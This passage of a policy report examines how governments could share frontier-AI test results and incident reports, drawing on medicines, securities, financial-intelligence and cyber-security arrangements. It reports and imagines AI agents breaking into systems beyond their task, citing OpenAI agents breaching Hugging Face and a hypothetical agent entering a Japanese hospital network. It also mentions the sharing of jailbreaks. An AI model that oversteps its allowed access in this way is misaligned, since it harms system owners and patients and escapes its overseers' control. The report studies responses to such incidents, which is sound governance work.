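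The aviation approach fits the companies' employees better. Thousands of people work at the leading developers, so an engineer who reported a hidden incident to an independent body could more easily stay anonymous. Such a channel would also make exposure more likely, giving the company more reason to report first. It would need to protect reporters from retaliation by their employer, which ASRS does only by hiding their names.

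*Outside detection* probably works well for AI incidents that reach other people's systems. A website's operators could notice an attack by an AI agent, much as the Swedish power plant's workers detected fallout from Chernobyl, and a government could collect that evidence without waiting for the developer. Incidents that stay inside a laboratory leave no such evidence outside it, so governments would need inspectors, access to logs or employees willing to talk.

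Deadlines and legal duties have a weaker record on their own. In January 2020, China missed the 24-hour deadline for answering the World Health Organization's questions about the outbreak in Wuhan. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires states to report accidents that could affect other countries "forthwith", but this did not produce an explanation for the ruthenium detected across Europe in 2017. A duty is more useful when others can find out that a state or company has broken it.

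States can report an incident quickly even when its cause is disputed. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that NASA does not verify the reports it receives, so reporters can describe what happened without proving why. Annex 13 separates the early facts from the final explanation, but its 12-month target for the explanation would be too slow for frontier AI, since Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 after 12 weeks.

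Publishing some AI reports in a public database like ASRS's would be dangerous. A report of a confusing runway sign is of little use to a criminal, but a method for getting around a model's safeguards could work on every copy of that model. The IRS's restricted access suits those reports better. The developer would still have to tell anyone who could fix the problem, as ASRS does with its alerts.

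Exchanging evidence for benefits could help smaller allies, though they start from a different position than Indonesia did because American companies hold most of the information about frontier models. But when an AI agent breaks into a foreign server, the server's owner has logs that the developer may need to reconstruct what happened. An ally could offer those logs in return for the full findings and warnings about similar incidents elsewhere. It would have much less to offer if the incident happened entirely inside the developer's systems.

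## How do regulators share companies' secrets across borders?

Regulators routinely send companies' secrets to their foreign counterparts, under agreements that specify who may read them and for what purpose. A medicines regulator that inspects a factory learns how the company makes its drugs, much as AISI learns what a developer's unreleased model can do. In both cases, the company may not want a foreign government to have that information. Medicines and securities regulators share a great deal, partly because they can order companies to hand information over, which most AI institutes cannot do.

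### Medicines

In 1998 the United States and the European Union agreed to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but never fully carried out that part of the agreement. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had confidentiality agreements with European regulators since 2003, according to Center for Biosimilars' *FDA Agrees to Share Full Inspection Reports With the European Union*, but these did not let it share full inspection reports. European regulators sent the FDA complete reports and got back copies with the secrets removed. FDA Law Blog's *Another Brick in the Wall* points out that the redacted copies gave them little help in deciding whether to act against an American factory.

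American law was the obstacle. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Communications with foreign government officials* (2015), the FDA could share ordinary confidential business information if it judged that this would serve public health. For trade secrets about manufacturing, it generally needed the company's written permission. Congress created a way around this in 2012. The conditions are in U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, and an exchange now works like this:

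1. The law authorises the FDA to give certain trade secrets to a foreign government without asking the company.
2. The head of the FDA certifies that the foreign government has both the legal authority and a "demonstrated ability" to protect trade secrets. Nobody else at the agency can sign this.
3. The foreign government promises in writing to keep the information secret unless the company agrees to its release or the US declares a relevant public health emergency.
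4. The foreign regulator asks for a report. The FDA decides whether to send it and marks what is not public.
5. The foreign regulator may use an inspection report only for civil regulation, so it could not use one to prosecute a factory manager.

The FDA can send an inspection report only to a government that has the power to get the same information itself. That condition does not apply when the FDA wants to warn a partner about a drug that is reasonably likely to kill or seriously harm people.

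The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which coordinates drug regulation in the EU, signed the written promise in 2017 together with the European Commission's health department. In the text the FDA published, they say that if a court or parliament demands the information, they will ask permission to tell the FDA, and if they have to hand it over, they will try to keep it from the public. They can pass trade secrets on to an EU country's regulator only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA. None of this is legally binding. The FDA's main protection is that a leak could "seriously jeopardize" further cooperation, which both sides need.

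The 2012 law also lets the FDA refuse freedom of information requests for certain drug information that a foreign agency gave it voluntarily and in confidence. This protection ends on a date the two governments agree on, or after 36 months if they set none. Congress and American courts can still demand the information.

#### Trusting someone else's inspection

The FDA assessed European regulators' factory inspections separately, because a regulator that can keep secrets may still inspect poorly. From 2014 it sent experts to watch the EU audit each country's inspectors against 78 indicators. It then reviewed their training records, rules on conflicts of interest and sample reports. According to the FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023), a regulator could pass without following the same procedures as the FDA. The EU also assessed the FDA. The first European regulators passed in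 November 2017 and the last, Slovakia's, in July 2019, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Either side may still inspect any factory, and the two may respond differently to the same findings.

By December 2019 the FDA had put off 157 inspections in the EU after reading European reports. European inspectors had also done 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA had done 14 at theirs, according to Abdoo (2019), in *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex*. The 157 inspections put off amount to fewer than six for each of the 28 national systems the FDA had spent five years assessing, but many of those systems had passed the assessment only that year. In its 2019 annual report, quoted in the trade article *MRA*, the FDA said that partners' reports had already let it cut routine surveillance inspections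 in the EU by 25%.

RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that inspections under mutual recognition rose from 44 in the 2022 financial year to 198 in 2024. These totals can include Britain, which got its own agreement with the FDA when it left the EU, and Switzerland, whose agreement took effect in 2023. In 2025 the number fell to 61, compared with 1,248 inspections by the FDA itself, according to the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. The FDA did not explain the fall. That same year it used a record 69 partner inspections to help decide whether to approve drugs, so it still trusted its partners' work.

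These figures measure work avoided. It is harder to tell whether medicines became safer. Abdoo, an FDA official, acknowledged that a National Academies committee had found surprisingly little data on how well such agreements work anywhere.

### Securities

Financial fraud investigators often need records from several countries. Someone in London might trade shares in Hong Kong through a Swiss bank, using a company registered in Panama. In 2002, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global association of market regulators, adopted an agreement that lets any signatory ask any other for help.

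To join IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2002), a regulator has to prove that it has the legal powers to help other members. It answers nine questions and attaches the laws that support its answers. It must be able to obtain records of trades and bank transfers, find out who really owns a company, and take or compel statements. It must also be able to give this information to a foreign regulator even when it has no interest of its own in the case, and no bank secrecy law may prevent it from doing so. Experts from other member regulators check the answers, but they assess only what the law allows, so a regulator with strong powers and hardly any staff could pass.

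Signatories promise each other the "fullest assistance permissible". If Brazil's regulator asks Canada's for a suspect's bank records, Canada's regulator should get them from the bank. It can refuse if helping would break Canadian law or harm the public interest, or if Canada is already prosecuting the same people over the same facts. It has to give its reasons, and it cannot refuse on the grounds that the conduct would be legal in Canada. Regulators can make urgent requests by telephone and confirm them in writing afterwards.

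The Brazilian regulator may use the records for the investigation it described, including in a public enforcement case or to assist a criminal prosecution. It needs Canada's consent to use them for any unrelated purpose. If a court orders it to hand over the records, it must warn Canada first and raise whatever legal objections it can.

The agreement had eight signatories in its first year and 129 by its twentieth anniversary, according to Mondo Visione's *The IOSCO MMoU*. Covering every pair of 129 regulators would take 8,256 separate agreements, so a single text saved a great deal of negotiation. IOSCO counted 56 requests in 2003 and more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s. Mondo Visione reports more than 5,500 at the anniversary, probably also for a single year.

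#### Did the entry test change laws?

IOSCO's requirements for joining its information-sharing agreement probably led at least some countries to change their laws. IOSCO tells a regulator that doesn't qualify which powers it lacks. If the regulator commits to getting them, IOSCO lists it among the members that are not yet full signatories. South Korea and Uruguay were both on that list. DerivSource reports that they changed their legal systems to close the gaps IOSCO had identified, and then became full signatories.

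IOSCO also pressed its members to sign its information-sharing agreement. In 2005 it gave them until 2010 to sign or commit to signing, and in 2013 it began publishing a watch list of those that had not signed. A regulator could show its parliament exactly which clause was missing from the country's law and what foreign help the country was losing without it.

Some of these reforms would have happened without the entry test. Governments also wanted foreign investment, and many were tightening their market laws for other reasons after the 2008 financial crisis. We can't know exactly which reforms the test caused. Still, the South Korean and Uruguayan changes matched specific gaps found in an outside assessment, which is better evidence of the test's influence than the growth in signatories alone.

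When IOSCO later wanted signatories to do more, it created a second agreement for regulators that were ready, rather than rewriting the 2002 one, which would have needed every signatory's support. The *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* cites lessons from the financial crisis and adds new kinds of help, such as freezing assets and obtaining telephone records. Regulators without those powers can stay in the original agreement.

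### Financial intelligence

Banks must tell a national agency, called a financial intelligence unit, about transactions that look like money laundering. More than 170 of these units belong to the Egmont Group, which was founded in 1995. To join, a unit needs existing members to sponsor it and assess whether it meets the group's standards.

Egmont's rule on prior consent is a form of originator control. If the French unit sends the Japanese unit a report about a bank account, the Japanese unit needs the French unit's consent to give it to the police or use it for any purpose other than the one they agreed. Under Egmont's principles, the French unit should consent promptly and as widely as possible unless, for example, disclosure could damage an investigation. Members send these messages over the Egmont Secure Web, an encrypted network that the US unit, FinCEN, ran for many years. They should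 answer routine requests within about a month.

A 2019 European Commission review found that some EU financial intelligence units answered requests late and that many failed to forward reports concerning other member states, although EU law required them to. The units already had a secure European network for sending the reports, so the more likely causes were too few staff, incompatible rules about what they could share, or little to gain from helping another country's investigation.

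In July 2017, Egmont suspended Nigeria's unit over doubts about how it protected confidential information and whether it was independent of the anti-corruption agency that housed it. Nigeria made the unit independent by law in 2018, and Egmont lifted the suspension that September. This case is stronger evidence than IOSCO's growth that conditional membership leads countries to reform, because the penalty came before the reform and ended soon after it.

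In October 2019, Vatican police raided the Vatican's own financial intelligence unit and took documents that may have included other countries' secrets. The Egmont Group, an international body of financial intelligence units, disconnected the unit from its network the next month. It reconnected the unit in January 2020, after the Vatican gave assurances about how it would treat foreign information. An AI institute could face the same problem if police or prosecutors seized its files in a case against a developer.

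### Cyber security

Cyber defenders often need to warn each other within hours, so they cannot negotiate over each document. Instead, they use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. British officials devised it in the early 2000s, and FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, now maintains it.

| Label | Who may read the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individual people who received it |
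| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need it |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not the public |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than it allows must ask the sender. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models without permission. The agencies marked their advisory TLP:CLEAR, so allied governments could pass it to their own companies immediately. If the agencies had also wanted to identify the accounts the Chinese companies had used, they could have listed them in a separate TLP:AMBER document.

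The labels have two weaknesses for AI testing. They are not legally binding, and they limit who may read information but not how readers may use it. If AISI sent the European Commission's AI Office a test result marked TLP:RED, the label alone would not stop an official who read it from opening an investigation.

#### What AI companies share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement that does limit use. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they signed it in March 2025. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it covers three kinds of information:

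- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks
- threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. If Google sent Meta successful jailbreaks, Meta could use them to strengthen its own model's refusals but not to make the model better at persuading customers. Google would probably struggle to tell if Meta broke that rule.

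The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have used the agreement to share information about security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It credits these exchanges with concrete improvements but does not give the number of reports or describe a case, so outsiders cannot verify this. Some important developers, including xAI and the Chinese companies, are not members.

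There is no public sign that governments receive anything through the agreement. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share with "government partners". The following month its director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee that many developers already had their own voluntary channels to the US government, including CAISI. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked policymakers to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain what they give the government.

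Competitors that discuss their products in private can look like a cartel under antitrust law. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) describes a proposed American bill to keep that risk from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Other companies are also setting up exchanges. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance plans a Shared AI Findings Exchange.

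The Forum also argues that sharing information should not trigger a legal duty to report an incident, because companies would then share less. Aviation's experience with confidentiality supports this. But the rule would also suit the companies, since six of them could discuss a dangerous near miss without any government hearing about it. Governments could prevent that by protecting what companies say in the exchange and requiring them to report the underlying event separately.

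### Speed, depth and enforcement

| Arrangement | Speed | What recipients can get | What happens if someone breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA and European regulators | Years to set up, then reports on request | Full inspection reports, including trade secrets | The other side can stop sharing |
| IOSCO | Written requests, or telephone in urgent cases | Bank, trading and ownership records, and witness statements | Peer review, public notice, suspension or expulsion |
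| Egmont Group | About a month for a routine request | Reports of suspicious transactions and related records | Suspension from the group or its network |
| Traffic Light Protocol | As fast as the sender can send it | Whatever the sender chooses | Senders may stop trusting the recipient |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not public | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Not public |

The arrangements for deep sharing took the longest to build because each side had to be sure of the other's laws before sending anything. IOSCO has the most developed penalties. Its agreement is not legally binding either, but IOSCO can enforce the rules because members value what they would lose. A fraud investigator can usually wait weeks for bank records, but a hospital with a flaw that an AI agent can exploit may need a warning the same day. The Traffic Light Protocol is the better model for such warnings,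 even though it offers the sender the least protection.

### What works without the power to compel?

These arrangements depend on powers that most AI institutes lack. A company that wants to sell drugs in the United States has to let the FDA inspect its factories, so it cannot retaliate by locking inspectors out when the FDA shares a report with Europe. But a developer that dislikes what AISI shares can stop providing models. AISI would also fail an entry test like IOSCO's, because it cannot demand records or make anyone answer questions.

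The FDA may send inspection reports only to governments that could obtain the information themselves. If governments copied this rule for AI, few AI institutes would qualify to receive information, but the European Commission would, because the AI Act lets it demand information from developers. The rule would therefore favour the recipient that developers have most reason to fear. The FDA's exception for warnings about deadly drugs would suit AI better, since it does not depend on the recipient's powers.

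For some purposes, regulators can rely on a company's consent instead of legal compulsion. The FDA's older rules let it share business secrets when the company agreed in writing, and an AI institute could ask for the same permission before it starts testing. The developer would specify which foreign institutes may see the results, in how much detail, and what they may do with them. If AISI tested five models a year from one developer and wanted to send the results to four allies, it would need 20 permissions if it asked each time. With a standing agreement it would need only one, and it would know before a crisis whom it could warn. The developer could still refuse, or agree to share results only after a model's release.

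Several other features depend on the recipient's behaviour, not on the sender's power over companies. An institute can check whether an ally's laws protect secrets from freedom of information requests. It can also restrict the use of results to research and require the ally to notify it if a court demands them. Governments can follow IOSCO's example by listing the institutes that fall short and telling each one what it must change. These safeguards may matter even more where testing is voluntary, because they give developers a reason to consent.

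A network's penalties work only if its members have something valuable to lose. The Egmont Group could put pressure on Nigeria because its other members hold intelligence that Nigeria's financial intelligence unit wanted. They have that intelligence because banks are legally required to report to them. A new AI network with few results to share would have little to withhold from a careless member.

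An institute without legal powers also cannot force companies to provide new information for an ally. If Japan asked AISI for the logs of an American AI agent that had entered a Japanese server, AISI could pass the request to the developer but could not make the developer answer. The AI companies in the Frontier Model Forum exchange secrets without a legal order, but each expects useful information from the other five. A government that wanted the same treatment would have to offer something in return, such as skilled testing or intelligence about who is trying to steal the company's models.

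## What arrangement would fit frontier AI?

Allies would probably do better with several limited agreements than with one new organisation. A few institutes could exchange full test results with the developers' consent. Any state could get direct notice when an AI agent enters its systems, and a wider group could pool incident reports with the names removed. Governments proposed parts of this in autumn 2026, but none of the proposals is publicly known to have led to a working exchange, and the United States has not signed the main ones.

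### What governments and researchers have proposed

The year's first proposals came from companies. At a closed-door G7 lunch in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested a US-led alliance to set rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Canada supported the idea but nothing binding came of it. The G7 leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that OpenAI wanted an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown in frontier development if safety work fell behind.

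In September Canada proposed a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared such a body to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis. That board coordinates financial rules and reviews its members' progress, but national authorities still inspect the banks. A board that tested models itself would need much more access to companies than the Financial Stability Board has.

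Leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had issued a broader appeal the day before. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) asks companies for mandatory pre-deployment testing and governments for shared reporting of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries among the first signatories.

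President Trump told the UN on 22 September that his government opposed any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, a reporter asked Solomon whether Canada was leading the international effort, and he pointed to the country's work at home (BNN Bloomberg, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026).

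Norway and Finland hosted a follow-up meeting online on 28 October, where Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested starting with a pilot. Interested countries would agree on categories of incident, then test ways to exchange reports securely. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that Wong wanted to include near misses, and failures that users notice before developers do. The hosts promised expert-level talks but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

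The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) contains the most detailed commitments. Nine countries and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, signed it in Paris on 9 November. They agreed to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, but did not promise to exchange sensitive test results privately. On incidents, they only recognised the value of agreeing on classifications, sharing timely information and exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help.

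| Proposal | Participants | Powers | Information covered | US position | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's technology stability board | Canada raised it with G7 and other G20 countries | Would evaluate models before release; no enforcement powers announced | Tests of unreleased models | Trump rejected global control of AI; no specific answer to Canada is public | Ministers were discussing it in late September |
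| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | At first 20 countries and the European Commission; 22 countries by late October | None | Serious incidents; common testing standards | Did not sign | Leaders held a follow-up meeting in October |
| Singapore's incident pilot | Any interested countries | None; voluntary | Incidents and near misses | Not public | Hosts promised expert talks |
| Paris Declaration | Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone; nine companies | None; each signatory carries out its own promises | Non-sensitive test findings; alerts about serious incidents | Did not sign | Signed on 9 November |

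Some researchers would go much further. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of these models and could pause their development. No current institute has that power over foreign developers. The threshold could also miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

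The United States seems to object more to international control than to cooperation itself. In November it and eight partners agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). An exchange of warnings among trusted partners might therefore have a better chance in Washington than anything that looks like a global regulator.

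### Which design suits which problem?

| Problem | Design with the best record | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-riding on testing | Joint work, with each member responsible for part of it | NATO members share data from jointly owned aircraft more freely than their own; small states did much of the Network's third exercise | Members may share the same errors and find it hard to work alone |
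| Silence about incidents | Confidential reports to a body that cannot punish the reporter | US aviation reports rose about tenfold after NASA took over; Danish reports halved when confidentiality ended | Some violations go unpunished |
| Leaks | Few readers, originator control and sanitised warnings | The Five Eyes have shared secrets this way for 80 years | Warnings take longer, and other allies learn less |
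| Company distrust | Written limits on who may use information and for what | Medicines and securities regulators exchange company secrets under such limits | Agreements take years, and these regulators have legal powers that AISI lacks |
| Exclusion by the leading state | Skills or data that the leading state needs | Britain and the US each had codebreaking skills the other needed in 1943; New Zealand's signals agency stayed in the Five Eyes network after 1985 | Expensive, and the US still withheld some intelligence from New Zealand |

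The evidence in the last row is the weakest, because no design has reliably stopped a leading state from withholding information. Some of the other rows conflict with each other. Anonymity encourages reporting but can hide which model an ally needs to switch off. Keeping a group small limits leaks but leaves out many countries where incidents will happen. It therefore makes sense to handle test results and incident reports separately.

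### Two illustrative cases

The following cases, with imaginary companies, findings and deadlines, show how a combined arrangement might work. Before anything goes wrong, each government names a contact who can answer at any hour. Each developer also signs a standing consent listing the foreign institutes that may receive its results, and those institutes promise to use the results only for research and defence.

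#### A dangerous capability in an unreleased American model

CAISI finds that a model due for release in 30 days can break into the control software of water-treatment plants. The developer has agreed that AISI can see the full results and that Canada and Japan can receive warnings.

| Day | What happens | Who receives information |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | CAISI reports the finding with its evidence | The developer and US cyber defenders |
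| 1 | CAISI sends a warning that gives the type of software, the severity and the planned release date, with a reference number | Contacts in Britain, Canada and Japan |
| 1 | US cyber defenders describe the flaws but not the model | The software's maker |
| 3 | CAISI sends the full report, with test conditions, methods and transcripts, and the developer gives AISI access to the model | AISI |
| 13 | AISI reports what it found with its own tools | CAISI and the developer |
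| 14 | Each government tells water companies to install the maker's update | Water companies, which do not learn which model found the flaws |
| 58 | CAISI and AISI publish a summary without attack methods, four weeks after release | Everyone |

AISI's separate test could change the decision on whether to delay the release. With the starting risk and error rates from the earlier example of two positive tests, a second independent warning would raise the probability of danger from 69% to 95%. If AISI found nothing, the probability would fall back to 20%, and the two teams would have a strong reason to compare transcripts before anyone decides.

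The standing consent would need an exception for emergencies. If a model could plausibly kill people, CAISI should be able to send the short warning even to a government the developer had not listed, much as the FDA can warn partners about a deadly drug. CAISI could still wait for consent before sending the full report.

The plan could fail on the first day if the NSA classified the finding, because CAISI might then be unable to send even the warning. The arrangement could borrow a rule from the UKUSA agreement and require the United States to tell its partners when it was withholding something and roughly describe it. Britain would then know to ask for the finding, but the United States could still refuse.

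#### An agent that breaks into an ally's hospital

A British company is training an AI agent, which breaks into a Japanese hospital's network while looking for medical statistics. The company discovers this in its logs.

1. Within 24 hours, the company notifies Japan's contact directly and copies in Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It identifies the system and explains how the agent got in and whether the weakness is still open. It labels anything it has not confirmed.
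2. Within 72 hours, it sends a preliminary report on the model, the agent's task, the safeguards in place and any similar cases. Everyone who receives this report also receives the corrections.
3. Japan secures the hospital's network and gives British investigators the relevant logs. In return, it gets their full findings.
4. Within a week, the two governments tell other members which model was involved and what traces to look for in their own systems. They do not name the hospital.
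5. Investigators independent of the company establish the cause and check that its remedy works.
6. The governments add the case to a shared record, without the names of the company, model or hospital or the exact date. Developers and a wider group of countries can read it.

Existing rules would not lead to most of these steps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief by Zaheed Kara, examines what happened after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

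GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to models in training, testing or internal use. It also recommends requiring developers to preserve specified data and creating more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever ran it. Tracing would help in this case if the hospital noticed the intruder before the company did.

The brief also proposes trials of "safe harbor" arrangements, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. The protection could cover the breach itself but end if the company left the agent running or destroyed its logs. Without that limit, a company could use a quick report to avoid responsibility for continuing a dangerous test.

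The Medicare breach showed that even a 24-hour deadline helps only once the company has found the incident. Governments could find other delays by rehearsing both cases. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports that G7 finance officials already plan such exercises but have set no date. A rehearsal that included hospitals and AI institutes might reveal an unattended mailbox before an emergency.

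### The main choices

#### A small group or a wide one?

For full results on unreleased models, the case for sharing within a small group is stronger. A small group can agree on security rules quickly and has fewer people who might leak a secret, and one or two good second tests provide most of the benefit. For incident reports, breadth matters more, because a wide group sees more incidents and includes more of the places where AI agents do damage.

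Wong's approach could accommodate both. He suggested that smaller groups of interested countries from different regions lead particular tasks. Britain, Canada, Japan and Singapore could, for example, agree on a reporting form and test it for six months before inviting others to use it. Countries that joined later might resent rules they had not helped write, so the first group would need to be willing to change them.

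#### Security services or civilian institutes?

Security services already have cleared staff and encrypted networks, and they can connect a test result with intelligence about who might exploit it. But they may want to use a weakness themselves, and their secrecy makes it hard to warn potential victims such as hospitals. Civilian institutes find it easier to work with developers, publish methods and include countries outside the Five Eyes, although their computers are probably easier targets for foreign spies.

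The institutes should probably run the exchange and use secure government networks only for the small part that needs them. Britain and Canada have taken a step towards this by agreeing to use Five Eyes channels for "sensitive reporting". It is harder to settle who decides what is sensitive. If an intelligence agency could classify any result indefinitely, the civilian exchange might soon contain only harmless findings. A deadline for issuing a sanitised warning would limit that power.

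#### Voluntary or binding?

Governments can start a voluntary exchange immediately and correct its mistakes without renegotiating a treaty. Developers are also more likely to offer early access if they keep some control. The drawback is that companies still decide how, when and what to report after their systems escape control, as *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out. They also have more reason to withhold an incident the more it would embarrass them.

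Binding rules address that problem better, but a treaty could take years and would do little for safety if the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, stayed out. A mixture looks more practical. Each government could require companies under its jurisdiction to report serious incidents to the affected state, while governments exchanged test results voluntarily. National laws would differ, but other countries could pass theirs without waiting for the United States.

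#### One testing body or several?

A shared body would save money and spare developers from repeating the same work for ten governments. It would also give small countries access to expertise they could not afford alone. But if its test missed a danger, every member would miss it, and one break-in could expose everyone's secrets. Thurnherr warns that institutes that avoid all duplication may create a research "monoculture". A strategy also becomes harder to correct once many institutes have adopted it.

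Suppose a thorough test costs 10 units, so ten allies sharing one would pay 1 unit each. Under the earlier assumptions about independent tests, a second team would cost each ally another unit and cut the chance of missing a danger from 20% to 4%. A third team would also cost each ally a unit, but would cut the chance only from 4% to 0.8%. Two or three independent teams therefore look like a better use of money than one central laboratory or ten national ones.

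Canada's proposed board could coordinate those teams without doing the tests itself. It could keep a list of qualified institutes, divide up the work and pay for checks that no single country wants to fund. A board with this role would resemble the Financial Stability Board more closely than a new international laboratory would.

### The hardest objections

#### The United States can leave or veto

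No agreement can force the United States to keep sharing. Even a 10% annual chance of a suspension would mean a 41% chance of at least one within five years. Allies should therefore plan for the exchange to keep working while the United States is absent.

Much of the arrangement could work without the United States. Allies could still test released models, report incidents on their own territory and exchange results on models from their own companies. They could also study open models, which trail the leading closed ones by only a few months at hacking. The European Commission can demand information from American developers that sell in Europe, although they would object if it passed the information on. Allies could not replace early access to American models, which may matter most for the most dangerous capabilities.

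Allies can at least limit what the United States can veto. If CAISI and AISI put their findings in one report, originator control may let either government block all of it. Keeping the findings in separate documents would let Britain share its own results if the developer agreed. Requiring unanimous consent for every alert would give each member, including the United States, far more power to stop warnings than it needs to protect its own secrets.

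#### Secrecy weakens public accountability

Secrecy would prevent people outside government from knowing whether ministers had ignored a warning or protected a favoured company. Confidential exchanges between officials and developers could also replace regulation. Even when secrecy prevents harm, voters may have to wait months to learn that their government allowed the release of a model it knew was dangerous.

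Governments could reduce the harm from secrecy by publishing summaries after a fixed delay, along with annual figures on how many warnings they received, how long each took to arrive and how many led to action. A parliamentary committee or independent auditor should also be able to read the underlying files, because totals can be wrong. The FAA's undercount of near-collisions was discovered only when outsiders compared its figures with the original reports. The Paris Declaration also promises confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could reveal warnings that officials had hidden.

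#### An allied club could deepen rivalry with China

Chinese officials could see an exchange among American allies as a way to coordinate against Chinese companies, especially if it handled export controls as well as safety. Relations were already getting worse, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Allies could reduce this suspicion by keeping safety warnings separate from the nine-government effort on China-related risks, and by testing their own companies' models as strictly as they test Chinese ones. Suspicion would probably remain, since the same governments would be involved in both the warnings and the China effort.

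The United States has shown it can discuss incidents with a rival. American officials announced plans for an incident line with China before President Xi's September visit to Washington, though the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). If the line opens, an allied exchange could use it to send urgent warnings.

Countries outside both camps have a stronger complaint. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital in Brazil, the hospital would need the warning whether or not Brazil belonged to the arrangement. The duty to notify should therefore depend on where the harm occurs. Such a notice reveals less than a test result does, because part of the evidence is already on the victim's servers. It could still show an unfriendly government how to exploit the same weakness elsewhere, so the first message might explain how to fix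 the weakness and leave out the rest of the agent's methods.
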